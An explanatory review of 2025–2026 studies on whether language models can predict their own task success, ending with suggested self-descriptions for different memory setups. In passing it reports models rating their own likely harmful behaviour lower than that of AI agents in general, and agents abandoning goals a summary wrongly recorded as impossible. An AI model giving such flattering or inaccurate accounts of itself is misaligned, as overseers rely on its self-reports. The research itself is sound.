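In the first of three coding experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More generally capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

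The second experiment tested what happens when a model can see its earlier results. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context window. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 of these sequences, and each contract had an even chance of being a task the model could solve.

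By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models still put their average chance of success above 50%, despite failing half the time, and AUROC improved only slightly for most of them.

Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by accepting fewer contracts. To profit from this, it must already have been somewhat able to tell which tasks it would complete, because a model that declined contracts at random would still fail half of those it accepted.

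The models also had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so the experiment can't show how much they would have learned from the results alone. Every contract was a Python task from the same benchmark, so the experiment does not test whether the added caution would carry over to other kinds of work.

In the third experiment, ten models attempted 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. They estimated their chance of success after every call. All were overconfident on average, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first step. Some of the overconfidence may be an artefact, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs.

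### Predictions before, during and after a long task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt and again after seeing the finished code. In a further condition, the prompt told it to look for bugs first. The table gives average estimates, with AUROC in brackets. (Some of the averages come from adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate.)

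| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance, but the AUROC values are imprecise. For the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after the attempt, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.46 to 0.70. The bug-hunting prompt lowered that model's estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates improved calibration far more.

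Opus 4.5 also underestimated its chance of success late in its runs. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. The estimate fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 points on runs that failed, so a drop in confidence was not a reason to stop a run.

The estimating agents could read the code but not run it. An agent that could test its own repair might judge it better.

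In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models researched difficult questions online with up to 80 tool calls, stating their confidence at every step. Their confidence was much more informative at the end of a run, when the average AUROC was 0.85, than halfway through, when no measure of confidence exceeded 0.60. Li and colleagues think this is because agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of approach, so an estimate made halfway was often about a plan the agent later dropped.

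The 0.85 may be higher than Kaddour and colleagues' values because an agent can check a research answer against the clues in the question, while a software repair has to pass tests the agent can't see. The studies also differed in memory, since Li and colleagues' agents rated their own work with the record of it in context, while the reviewers in the coding study saw only the finished code. Neither study varied these conditions separately.

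A model with a low AUROC may still contain information about its chances of success. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted agents' success from the model's internal computation. In all nine combinations of model and environment, one of these methods did better than methods based on the model's output probabilities.

### Whether the predictions are about the model itself

A model could predict its successes quite well just by recognising which tasks are hard for AI in general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether models also know about their own particular abilities by asking 20 of them whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes was no more likely to be right, after accounting for overall differences in performance. Mathematics appeared to be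 an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problems when asked whether they could.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found much the same with 12 models. One of its nine tests covered how well a model does in different subjects. The paper measured predictions by their correlation with the results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's results |
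|---|---|
| The model's estimate from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model's estimate after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Average results of other models | 0.83 |

Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so this test gives a model little chance to show knowledge specific to itself. But the pattern also held across all nine tests, most of which measured behaviour such as giving in to pressure. Across those nine, estimates based on the exact questions had an average correlation of 0.24 when models were asked about themselves and 0.28 when they were asked about AI agents in general. Models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

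### What a record or training adds

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, giving models their own results from other parts of a test raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. But when Claude Sonnet 4 used the same records to predict the other models' behaviour, the correlation was 0.28. The useful information was in the records, and a different model could use it at least as well.

A record can also preserve a model's underestimate of what it can do. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports that agents on long computer-security tasks achieved a goal about half as often in runs where it had been recorded as impossible in a summary, though they sometimes achieved it afterwards. That judgement may have discouraged further attempts, or those runs may already have been going badly.

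Training can improve a model's predictions of its own accuracy, but how far the improvement carries over depends on what researchers measure. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict how accurately they would answer factual questions. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics held out of training. But on questions unlike the training data, the predictions mainly tracked how consistently the model would choose the same answer. A model that reliably picks the same wrong answer would therefore predict high accuracy.

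*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports broader success. Training on one dataset improved results across ten tasks. But the paper mainly measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from the consistency of repeated answers. The two findings are therefore compatible, and learning to report consistency seems to carry over more easily than learning to recognise confident mistakes.

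In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on recorded agent attempts in three simulated environments, one at a time. Training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86, and matched or beat the trained model in two of the environments. Some of the model's apparent foresight therefore came from knowing how far the attempt had gone. In live runs, the trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

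### Rewriting "I cannot learn from experience"

A model without persistent memory that states "I cannot learn from experience" is underclaiming if earlier results remain in its context window, even if it keeps no notes. The statement is true of its weights, which stay fixed while people use it. Sonnet 3.5's weights were also fixed, but it declined more contracts after seeing its failures.

The table rewrites it for three harnesses, assuming fixed weights in each.

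| System | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| No notes | "My weights do not change during use. I can use results that are still in my context window, but I lose them when they drop out of it or the session ends." |
| Notes kept within a session | "My weights do not change during use. My harness saves notes, so I can use earlier results after they leave my context window, if the notes include them. It deletes the notes when the session ends." |
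| Memory across sessions | "My weights do not change during use. My harness keeps notes between sessions, and I can use what it retrieves from them. Only a test can show whether this improves my work on a given kind of task." |

The model can't reliably tell which of these statements applies to it, so the developer should put the relevant facts in the prompt and update them when the harness changes. To test whether memory across sessions improves performance, an evaluator could give the system the same series of tasks both with its notes and with an empty store. Testing it on a different kind of task would then show whether any improvement carries over.

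With memory across sessions, the system could also give a count instead of a general statement about its ability, such as "I fixed 14 of the last 20 bugs of this kind." Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up its own record could describe itself accurately without any special insight into its own workings. But an incomplete record can make the count misleading. If a system succeeds at 10 of 20 tasks but its notes include nine of the successes and three of the failures, it will report a 75% success rate instead of 50%. The harness should therefore log every attempt, along with the model version, the tools and an outcome that something other than the model has checked.
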